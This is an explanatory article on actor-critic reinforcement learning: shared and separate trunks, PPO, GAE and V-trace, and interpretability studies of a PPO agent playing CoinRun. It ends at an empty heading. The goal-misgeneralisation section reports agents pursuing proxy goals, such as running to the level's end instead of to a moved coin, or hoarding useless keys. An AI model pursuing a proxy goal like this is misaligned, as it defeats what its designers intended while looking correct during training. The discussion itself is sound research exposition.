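# Shared and separate actor and critic networks, and what a critic's readings reveal about the policy

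## What are an actor and a critic, and why read one to learn about the other?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a video game, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is often zero. Actor-critic methods are a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor, or policy, maps an observation to probabilities over the available actions, and the agent draws its next action from them. The critic, or value function, maps an observation to one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. In modern agents the two are either separate neural networks or two outputs of one network.

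The critic exists to help train the actor. Some people also read it to learn what a trained agent has learned, because its output is much easier to read than the actor's. How much this shows about the actor depends on how the two functions are connected and on what the reader wants to conclude.

### One episode in numbers

In an example game, a coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any reward. The agent picks up the coin on its third action. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 from the third step, 9 from the second and 8.1 from the first.

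The value of a state is the average return the current policy obtains from it, over all the ways the episode might go. Suppose that in the first state the policy jumps with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. Jumping leads to an average return of 7.2. Waiting often lets an enemy catch the character, so its average return is only 1.2. The value of the state is then 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 6. The advantage of an action is its average return minus the value of the state, so jumping has an advantage of +1.2 and waiting has an advantage of −4.8. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

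### How the critic trains the actor

A policy-gradient method adjusts the actor's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier. Its basic estimate of the right adjustment is the average, over all recorded steps, of

∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Âₜ

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in state sₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. The estimated advantage Âₜ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative Âₜ reverses the move.

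The raw return could replace Âₜ, but the estimate would be noisy. In the example, it would raise the probability of all three actions, good or bad, because the episode ended well. Such errors cancel over very many episodes. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state removes much of the noise without changing the average. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. That gradient equals the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own actions, so the average is also zero, and multiplying by the baseline keeps it zero. The critic's value estimate serves as this baseline.

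It can also do more. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built their estimator from the temporal-difference residual

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and V is the critic's output. The residual measures how much better or worse things look after the action than before it. If the critic is exact, δₜ is on average equal to the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from the current step onwards, with shrinking weights:

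Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate leans on the critic. At λ = 0 only δₜ remains. At λ = 1 the intermediate value terms cancel and the formula reduces to the observed return minus V(sₜ), so that the critic is a baseline and nothing else. In the example, let the critic's values for the three states be 6, 8 and 7:

| Step | Critic's value | Reward | Return | Âₜ at λ = 0 | Âₜ at λ = 0.95 | Âₜ at λ = 1 |
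|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 8.1 | +1.2 | +1.94 | +2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 9 | −1.7 | +0.87 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

If these values are exact and the game has no randomness, the second action was a mistake and the third recovered from it. With λ = 0, the estimate for the second action reflects the mistake, whereas with λ = 1 the second action also gets credit for the recovery, which only averaging over many episodes will correct. But with λ = 0, an inaccurate critic biases the actor's updates, and more data from the same critic will not remove the bias. Schulman and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best on their simulated robots.

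The critic is trained by regression to reduce the squared difference between its output and the discounted return that the agent went on to collect, or a related target. Schulman and colleagues updated the actor before the critic, because a critic that had already fitted the latest batch perfectly would make every residual zero and leave the actor nothing to learn from. If the two networks are separate and exchange no features, the critic affects the actor's weights only through Âₜ, which is one number per step.

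Most of the agents discussed below learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced to get several updates out of one batch of experience. Repeated updates on the same batch tend to carry the policy too far. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective, the average over steps of

min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

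Here ρₜ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant, typically 0.2. In the example, the old policy jumped with probability 0.8 and the estimated advantage was positive. The objective grows as the new policy's probability of jumping rises to 0.96, a ratio of 1.2, and is flat beyond that. If the agent waited on a recorded step and the advantage was negative, the objective stops improving once the probability of waiting has fallen from 0.2 to 0.16. When the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it and the penalty applies in full.

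Clipping removes the incentive for a large policy update but does not prevent one. Even so, it made a large difference on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes the clipped objective, with a learned value function and GAE, as its starting point. When the actor and critic share layers, PPO adds the critic's squared error to this objective and trains the whole network on the combined loss.

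### Trunks, heads, features and probes

In a network that plays from pixels, the trunk is the stack of layers that turns the image into a list of numbers useful for choosing actions or predicting value. A feature is one of those numbers or a weighted combination of them. For example, a feature might be large when a saw lies just ahead of the character and small otherwise. A head is the last layer or layers, which turn features into action probabilities or into a value. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) call what the trunk computes a "representation", and compare agents in which both heads share one representation with agents in which each head has its own.

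Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a network's activations carry information about the saw, because they can't tell by looking at a few hundred numbers. They freeze the network, record its activations on many observations, label each observation (saw ahead, no saw ahead), and train a small model, typically a linear one, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on observations it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable.

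A probe is a second model with its own training, and its success shows what information the features make available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between availability and causal use well established, but researchers took some time to recognize it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists conclusions that earlier studies drew from good probe accuracy, including that a linear probe reveals the features the network itself uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

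### Procgen and CoinRun

Much of the evidence on actors and critics comes from a handful of small video games. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed one of them, CoinRun, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar situations. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding moving and stationary obstacles that kill it on contact. Collecting the coin gives a fixed reward, the only one in the game. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones.

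The gap between the two scores was large. Cobbe and colleagues found that the smaller of their two main network designs overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still overfit somewhat with 16,000.

CoinRun then became the first game of Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses from 15 actions. The standard generalisation test trains agents on 500 levels in the hard setting or 200 in the easy one, then tests them on the full range of levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. A small training set is convenient, but it makes features harder to interpret. A network trained on 200 levels can learn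 to associate a particular background with what happened there, so a feature that looks like "coin nearby" may be a memory of one level.

### What a value reading appears to offer

On a single frame of CoinRun, the actor produces 15 probabilities. If "right" gets 0.9, the agent may be heading for the coin, for the wall behind it, or simply to the right. The critic produces one number for the same frame. Plotted over an episode, these numbers form a curve that may rise as the coin comes into view and dip when a saw appears. It is natural to read this curve as the agent's opinion of its situation, and easy then to treat whatever moves the curve as what the agent wants.

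What training fits the number to is narrower than that: a forecast of discounted reward under the current policy. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, where the coin pays 10, the forecast amounts to ten times the discounted chance of reaching it. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 in Procgen, and a near-optimal agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 500 steps is then worth about 6.1. So is a coin 50 steps away that it reaches 64% of the time. The reading alone cannot separate a long safe route from a short dangerous one. (The raw output is also in different units, since the standard Procgen set-up rescales rewards during training.)

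The forecast also depends on the policy. If the agent in the earlier example had jumped and waited with equal probability, the value of the first state would have been 4.2 instead of 6, even with the same game and the same return for each action. So a low reading can mean that a state is dangerous or that this policy handles it badly.

A PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions, so deleting the value head after training would not change how it plays. Any connection between the critic's readings and the agent's behaviour comes from training's effect on the actor's weights, or from features that both heads share.

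### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the critic that is large when a coin is in view and that raises the predicted value. There are four things the finding might support, and the later sections ask which of them each architecture allows:

1. The critic encodes the feature.
2. The actor encodes it.
3. The actor uses it.
4. The actor pursues what it stands for.

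If a probe on the critic's features can still detect the coin on new levels, the critic encodes the coin. When the actor and critic heads read the same trunk, it follows almost automatically that the actor encodes it too, but when they do not, the actor needs its own probe. The actor may also encode something that the critic lacks, so failing to find it in the critic does not show that it is missing from the actor.

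The actor uses the feature if changing it, with all else fixed, changes the action probabilities. Use is therefore a causal property, and testing for it requires intervening on the network. Work on language models also distinguishes encoding information from using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) set out to compare the information encoded in a representation with the information that a model relies on. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between an internal state carrying information about something and the system being able to exploit that information, and treats probes as a simple test of both. Even the second condition doesn't establish use, because a network may not use information that it could exploit.

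Showing that an agent pursues something takes still more evidence, because an agent can use a feature without aiming at the thing it represents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of gap in a game where only opening a chest earns a reward and each chest takes one key. The agent was trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key was worth fetching there, so an agent that used keys to open chests would have looked much like one that was after the keys themselves. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

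They also formally define what it means to pursue a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path through the game is under policies that optimise a reward function, averaged over candidate reward functions, with how probable it is under a policy that optimises nothing. A policy counts as goal-directed when the first probability is higher, and its candidate goals are the reward functions that best explain the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy is goal-directed in this sense but earns little of the intended reward.

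In their best-known example, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced this result. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Someone who had watched only the original levels could reasonably have concluded that the agent was after the coin, and a critic whose value rose as the agent neared the coin would have seemed to confirm it. But the actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Langosco and colleagues report that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic, unlike the actor, had also come to associate reward with a location.

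## What does a shared trunk guarantee?

With a shared trunk, the actor encodes whatever the critic encodes, but the actor doesn't have to use all of it. The trunk can hold features that greatly change the value without changing the action probabilities. Some algebra on the last layer shows how much room there is for such features.

### Three agents with one trunk

Most shared-trunk agents follow the layout of A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) trained on Atari games in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its trunk has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units. Both heads take the outputs of those 256 units as input. The policy head computes one score per action, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The value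 head computes a single weighted sum. The paper presents the policy and the value function with separate parameters, but the Atari agents shared every layer except the outputs. For simulated robots, Mnih and colleagues used two networks with no shared parameters, though they thought this detail was unlikely to be crucial.

PPO agents also come in both designs. Schulman and colleagues used A3C's network for PPO's Atari runs, and they listed as an advantage of PPO that it works when the policy and value function share parameters, which the earlier trust region policy optimisation did not allow. The robotics agents they used to measure the effect of clipping had separate networks. You therefore can't tell from an algorithm's name whether an agent has one trunk or two. Sharing is most common when the input is an image, as *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement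 Learning* (2022) notes, because features learned for one objective can help with the other.

People use the name IMPALA for two different things. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a training algorithm. Many worker processes, which the paper calls actors but which are unrelated to the actor in "actor-critic", play the game in parallel. Each worker copies the latest policy from a central learner, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends back its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities its copy gave to those actions. The learner has often updated its own policy several times before it uses this experience, so the data then come from a slightly outdated policy.

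A correction called V-trace deals with the lag. Let μ be the worker's policy and π the learner's. V-trace trains the critic towards the target

vₜ = V(sₜ) + Σₖ γᵏ (cₜ cₜ₊₁ … cₜ₊ₖ₋₁) ρₜ₊ₖ δₜ₊ₖ

where the sum runs over the steps that the worker recorded and δ is the temporal-difference residual. Both ρ and c are the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s) for the recorded action, cut off at a maximum. If the two policies agree and the cut-offs are at least 1, all the ratios equal 1 and the target becomes the ordinary return over n steps, completed with the critic's own estimate of what follows.

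The cut-off on ρ, written ρ̄, affects which policy the critic evaluates. Espeholt and colleagues show that a critic able to represent any function converges to the value of a policy between the worker's policy μ and the learner's policy π, with probabilities proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π). Suppose the learner jumps with probability 0.8, the worker's older copy jumps with probability 0.5, and ρ̄ = 1. The intermediate policy then jumps with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. If jumping leads to an average return of 7.2 and waiting to 1.2, as in the earlier example, the critic settles at about 5.5, whereas the learner's policy is worth 6 and the worker's 4.2. During training, an IMPALA value can therefore describe a policy that neither process follows, though the difference shrinks as the two policies converge.

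IMPALA is also the name of a neural network. Espeholt and colleagues tested the algorithm with two trunks, a shallow one with 2 convolutional layers and a deeper one with 15. The deeper one, usually called the IMPALA-CNN, became popular separately from the algorithm. Cobbe and colleagues trained it with PPO and made it the default for Procgen, where smaller networks often struggled with the variety of levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) likewise trains IMPALA networks on Procgen without the IMPALA algorithm.

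The IMPALA algorithm and the IMPALA-CNN network can easily be used separately. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents on games written by language models, ran both IMPALA and PPO with the IMPALA-CNN and with an older, smaller Atari network. Across 24 games, both algorithms ran about three times as fast with the smaller network. IMPALA processed 1.07 million steps per second with the smaller network and 350,000 with the IMPALA-CNN, while PPO processed 185,000 and 68,000. A Procgen agent described as "IMPALA" is often a PPO agent that uses the IMPALA-CNN, and its critic estimates the value of the current policy with no V-trace correction.

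### How two losses train one trunk

An agent with a shared trunk minimises a single joint loss:

L = L_policy + c · L_value − b · S

L_policy is the negative of PPO's clipped objective, or the equivalent in another algorithm. L_value is the critic's squared error, and S is the entropy of the action probabilities, a bonus that discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The coefficients c and b weight the critic's error and the entropy bonus. In PPO's Atari runs, c was 1 and b was 0.01. IMPALA scaled its value term by 0.5. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes A3C's loss in the same form, with a weight on the value term. These coefficients are hard to compare between programs because some define the value loss as half the squared error.

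Each head receives a gradient only from its own terms. The trunk receives all of them:

∇L = ∇L_policy + c · ∇L_value − b · ∇S

One backward pass computes this sum, and the optimizer uses it to update the trunk's weights once. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm this way, but with absolute error instead of squared error in the value term.

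The last layer shows what each loss contributes. Let h be the list of features that the trunk produces for one observation. The logits are Wh, where W is a matrix with one row per action, and the value is w·h, where w is a list with one weight per feature. (Constant terms make no difference here.) Suppose the agent took action a, with estimated advantage Â, and the target for the value was R. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, gradient descent then tries to move h in the direction

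Â Wᵀ(eₐ − π) + 2c(R − V) w

where eₐ is a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 elsewhere, and π is the list of action probabilities. This is the plain policy gradient, which PPO's clipped objective matches on the first update from each batch. The value term always points along w, forwards or backwards. Its size depends on how far off the forecast was, whichever action the agent took.

The scale of the rewards also affects how much the critic shapes the trunk. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the forecast errors grow tenfold, and so do the value head's weights once they have adjusted. The critic's pull on the trunk then grows a hundredfold, while the policy's grows tenfold at most, and not at all if the program rescales advantages. With the same c, the trunk can therefore be shaped mostly by the critic in one game and mostly by the policy in another. This is one reason to standardise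 rewards. Espeholt and colleagues clipped them to between −1 and 1 on single tasks.

### Interference between the two gradients

The policy and value losses can cause gradient interference in the trunk. If the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees, a small gradient step that reduces the value loss increases the policy loss.

Suppose a toy network has two features and two actions, run and jump. The feature h₁ is large when the ground ahead is clear, and h₂ is large when the coin is close. The logit for running is h₁ and the logit for jumping is −h₁, so they differ by 2h₁. The critic outputs a value of h₁ + 3h₂. On a frame where both features equal 1, the agent runs with probability 0.88 and the critic outputs 4.

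Suppose the agent jumps on this frame and collects a return of 5, so the advantage is +1. The policy term lowers h₁ by 1.76 (times the learning rate) to make jumping more likely. The value term raises h₁ by 2c and h₂ by 6c to correct the forecast. If c is 0.5, h₁ falls by a net 0.76. If c is 1, h₁ rises by a net 0.24, and the change in the trunk makes jumping slightly less likely even though the jump turned out well. The policy head's weights also shift towards jumping, which outweighs the trunk's effect in this example. If the agent had run and collected the same return, both terms would have raised h₁. How often the two losses conflict depends on the data.

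In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) argue that no choice of c removes the risk of interference. They also object that a shared network all but forces the policy and the critic to train on the same data for the same number of passes. In their Procgen experiments, PPO did best with three passes over each batch. When they varied the passes for the policy alone, a single pass was nearly always close to the best, while the critic benefited from more. They concluded that PPO had needed the extra passes to train its critic.

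Even so, they found sharing critical on Procgen, where they compared it against PPO with separate networks. They suggest that large image inputs make shared features valuable. In environments with simpler inputs, sharing was often unnecessary. Their evidence for interference is less direct, because their alternative to PPO changes both how much training the critic gets and which gradients reach the policy's features. A joint loss fairly clearly has drawbacks, but it is less clear how much of the harm comes from opposing gradients.

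Joint training gives the trunk some features that serve the policy, some that serve the critic's value predictions, and some that are compromises between the two, but no term in the loss distinguishes them.

### The value can move while the policy stays still

The softmax function gives action a the probability

exp(zₐ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where the z's are the logits. Adding the same number k to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(k), which cancels. Only differences between logits affect the policy.

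Subtracting the average of W's rows from each row therefore gives a centred matrix that produces the same probabilities as W for every h. The rows of this matrix add up to zero, so with 15 actions at most 14 rows are linearly independent. If a Procgen agent's trunk has 256 features, as in A3C, its policy depends on at most 14 independent linear combinations of those features. h can move any distance in the remaining 242 or more directions without changing the probability of any action.

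The value depends on one combination of features, defined by w, which is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part lies within the 14 policy directions. Its contribution to the value is a weighted sum of the centred logits, so it only restates the policy's preferences among the actions. The other part lies in the directions that don't affect the policy. Unless this part is exactly zero, there are 242 independent directions that change the value without changing the policy.

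If w pointed in a random direction, each of 256 perpendicular axes would account for 1/256 of its squared length on average, so the 14 policy directions would account for 14/256, or 5.5%. This is the baseline for a trained agent. Anyone with the weights of a shared-trunk agent can compute its actual share without running the game. Training might push the share well above 5.5%, since both heads learn from the same experience, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

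The toy network shows the effect with numbers:

| Situation | h₁ | h₂ | Value | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, coin far away | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Clear ground, coin close | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Blocked ground, coin close | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |

The value quadruples between the first two rows, but the policy does not change. Between the last two, the value falls by only a quarter, yet the agent goes from strongly preferring to run to having no preference. Someone watching the value would notice the coin and might miss the obstacle, which is the only thing affecting what the agent does. A probe on the trunk would correctly show that the actor encodes both features, but only h₁ passes the test for use in this network.

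If information about the coin is missing from the last layer of a shared trunk, neither head can use it on that frame. Showing that the information is missing is harder than showing that it is present, because a linear probe can miss information that the layer encodes nonlinearly. If the heads also have their own hidden layers, the actor and critic are guaranteed to encode the same features only up to the last shared layer.

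### Where the algebra stops

The last layer permits these 242 directions, but a trained agent may not have useful features in them. Even if it does, the value may still track the policy closely in practice.

One reason is that features are correlated during play. In the toy network, one tenth of the squared length of w lies in the direction that affects the policy. If h₁ and h₂ vary independently and by equal amounts, the difference between the logits accounts for 10% of the variance in the value. If their correlation is 0.9, it accounts for 89%, even though the weights are the same. Someone comparing value curves with actions on ordinary levels would see a strong relationship in the second case and could easily mistake it for a shared cause.

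Such relationships can break when the environment changes. In CoinRun, a trunk could have one feature for the coin, which mainly raises the value, and another for the wall at the end of the level, which mainly affects the action. The two would rise together on the training levels. If the coin moves elsewhere, as in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, they no longer rise together, and it becomes clear only then which of them drove the agent's behavior.

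Changing one unit in an earlier, convolutional layer usually changes many of the 256 features at once, and the combined shift will often have some component in the policy directions. The counting argument still works for a single frame and a very small change, so a layer with n units has at least n − 14 directions that leave the action probabilities unchanged. At the last layer, such directions are the same on every frame, but at earlier layers they vary because units switch on and off as the image changes. An early-layer feature that affects only the value in one situation may therefore affect the action in another.

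Memory weakens even that. For tasks in 3D environments, Espeholt and colleagues put an LSTM, a layer whose output feeds back into it at the next step, between the convolutional layers and the two heads. A change that raises the value without affecting the current action can therefore alter later actions through this memory. In these agents, a test of whether the policy uses the value information has to follow the agent over several steps.

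### Four ways to train a common trunk

Two agents with identical layers can differ in which losses update the trunk. In both agents, the actor encodes whatever the trunk holds, but the reason a feature is there and the meaning of a value reading differ.

A3C, IMPALA and shared-trunk PPO usually train the trunk on both the policy loss and the value loss. The critic predicts value from features that the actor also receives. Finding a feature in the trunk doesn't show which loss led the network to learn it. A feature may remain in the trunk only because it improves the value prediction, even if the policy head ignores it.

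The reading is also an average over situations that the trunk can't tell apart. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, which can arise when one critic is shared across many levels, with or without a common trunk. In one example, the critic can't distinguish between two environments. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy one, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. A policy that chooses about equally among the actions averages 0.90 in the first and 0.20 in the second, but the critic's estimate is 0.55 for both. Measured against 0.55, the worst action in the easy environment looks good and the best action in the hard one looks bad. Across all 16 Procgen games, giving the critic a label for each level raised the normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8% in the better of two designs. The actor did not receive the label.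 In an agent whose critic lacks such labels, a low reading may mean only that the critic has confused an easy level with harder ones.

**The critic's loss only.** Some agents that learn from pixels using stored experience, such as SAC+AE and DrQ-v2, block the policy's gradient before it reaches the trunk. SAC+AE also trains the trunk to reconstruct the image. The actor then has to work with features learned for other purposes. Finding a feature in the trunk is therefore no evidence that it was learned because it helps choose actions, and evidence that the actor uses it has to come from the actor's own layers. These agents have a partial safeguard, because their critics estimate the return of a state and an action together, and an accurate estimate requires information about how actions differ. The critics in A3C and PPO estimate the value of a state alone, so training a trunk only on their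 loss would not provide this safeguard.

With a stop-gradient between the trunk and the value head, only the actor's loss trains the trunk. The value head then works as a probe trained alongside the agent. If its predictions are accurate, the features shaped by the policy's loss contain enough information to predict return linearly. The value coefficient affects only how fast the head learns. The head still influences every policy update, because its output enters the advantage estimates.

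An accurate reading also needs a control. McInroe and colleagues compared robot-arm agents that received raw images with agents that received a compressed code from a separately trained network. They plotted the trunk's activations in three dimensions and coloured each point by reward. In both kinds of trained agent, states with similar rewards were close together. With the compressed code, this was also true of a trunk with random weights, before any reinforcement learning. The reward in this task mostly reflected how near the gripper was to the object, and the code had probably captured the gripper's position already. A value head could therefore do well on such a trunk even if the policy's loss had contributed nothing. Training the same head on an untrained trunk would show how much of its accuracy doesn't depend on the trunk's training.

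The single-network version of phasic policy gradient alternates between blocking the critic's gradient from the trunk and letting it through. While the gradient is blocked, the value head is a probe of the kind just described, but it reads features that the critic's loss helped shape in earlier phases. An accurate reading therefore doesn't show that the policy's loss alone would have produced those features, even if the gradient was blocked when the researcher saved the network.

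## What has been found inside shared-trunk agents?

The algebra of the last layer allows features that change the value without changing the policy. Experiments are needed to show how much trained agents use such features, and few researchers have studied how an agent's internals affect both outputs. In the most thorough attempt, in 2020, a team of interpretability researchers analyzed a PPO agent that plays CoinRun.

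### Object features found through the value output

The team trained the agent for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, with newly generated levels throughout. The agent has nine actions and no memory, and two small squares in the corner of each frame show its speed. Five convolutional layers feed two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units, and a final layer turns the 512 features into nine logits and one value. The policy and value heads therefore share everything except their weights in the final layer, where at most 8 independent directions in the 512-dimensional feature space affect the policy. The team read the value output as the discounted percentage chance of finishing the level.

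They worked mainly with the third convolutional layer. It has 32 channels, each of which is the output of one filter across the whole image. To find out which channels mattered to the value, they used attribution, which divides a network's output among its internal activations. Let a be the activations of the layer and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. Their method, integrated gradients, gives activation aᵢ the share

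aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual size, averages the value's sensitivity to aᵢ over that range, and multiplies the average by aᵢ to get that activation's share. The shares add up to F(a) − F(0). For example, if F(a) = a₁a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the output is 6 and each activation gets a share of 3. A simpler method, which multiplies each activation by the sensitivity at their actual size only, would give each a share of 6, and the total would be twice the output.

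One frame yields thousands of such shares. The team computed them for a few thousand frames and put them in a table with a row for every position in every frame and a column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One holds a handful of directions, each a weighted combination of channels, and the other records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team had entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. They labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. With four directions, they got one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or an enemy moving right.

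Factorising the attributions instead of the raw activations picks out channels that affect the value. It would miss a channel that guided the policy but didn't affect the value. The method can therefore find features in the trunk through the critic, but it can't measure what proportion of the policy's features can be found this way.

### Deleting a feature from the trunk

To check the labels, the team edited the network's weights by hand. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

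P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any list of activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, so that this layer no longer received anything along v. Most directions were close to a single channel, which makes the edit nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

The edit acts well before the network splits into two heads, so it takes the feature away from both. But the agent doesn't consult its value output while playing, and any change in how it plays must have come through the logits. The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed:

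| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left the rates of other failures roughly unchanged. General damage to the network would have raised those rates too. The second edit was slightly less specific, since collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, but this may be because enemies can change direction.

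This is good evidence that the policy used two features the team had found through the value output, so it supports the third of the four claims. But these features were only part of what the policy used. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, or 39% as much. When the team repeated the procedure, they could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

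Both edits concerned hazards, and a nearby hazard affects the best next action as well as the chance of finishing. A coin may raise the value without changing the best action, as in the toy network, so success with buzzsaws doesn't guarantee that the coin feature would pass the same test.

### Value errors with no effect on play

The team also used unusually large or small advantage estimates to search for frames on which the value output was wrong. On one frame, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background sat next to a wall and activated the coin feature. On another, it fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the agent's own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour.

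These cases are only weak evidence that a critic's reading can have nothing to do with the policy. The false coin and the false buzzsaw were in the shared layers, where the policy could respond to them too, and an error that lasts one frame gives the policy only one chance to choose a different action. The team attributed the lack of any effect to the errors' brevity. Comparing the action probabilities on the faulty frame with those on a corrected copy would be more informative, because it would reveal a shift too small to change the sampled action.

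A second difficulty is that attribution sometimes had an unexpected sign. On one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one position and lowered it at the position next to it. The team's best guess was that some objects nearly always occur together, so training doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. Their example was coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both solutions predict equally well on ordinary levels, and their predictions differ only when the coin and the wall appear separately.

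The most serious problem appeared when the team trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value output rose smoothly over an episode, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. The team took this to mean that the network had memorised how many steps were left in each level. Knowing the number of steps left would be enough to predict the value well. With γ = 0.999, an agent that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a value of about 90%, and this rises to about 95% when 50 steps are left.

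They then varied the number of training levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers judged how interpretable each agent's features were, by whether a feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. Averaged over agents and researchers, a selection of the results looks like this:

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
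|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

The figures in the last column are rough. One researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable in one of the agents trained on 100 levels, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The team proposed, based on these results, that interpretable features arise when the training levels are diverse enough, but called the idea highly unproven.

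The first row matters most for reading a critic. The agent finished practically every training level, and its value output was presumably accurate there, yet the features behind that output had little clear relation to objects in the game. Its score of 63% on new levels suggests that the policy had also learned things specific to the training levels. The team made its edits on the agent with unlimited levels, so they don't show whether this policy relied on the same background objects. Procgen's standard 200 or 500 training levels fall in the range where the team found features hardest to interpret.

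### An actor that runs past what its critic rates highest

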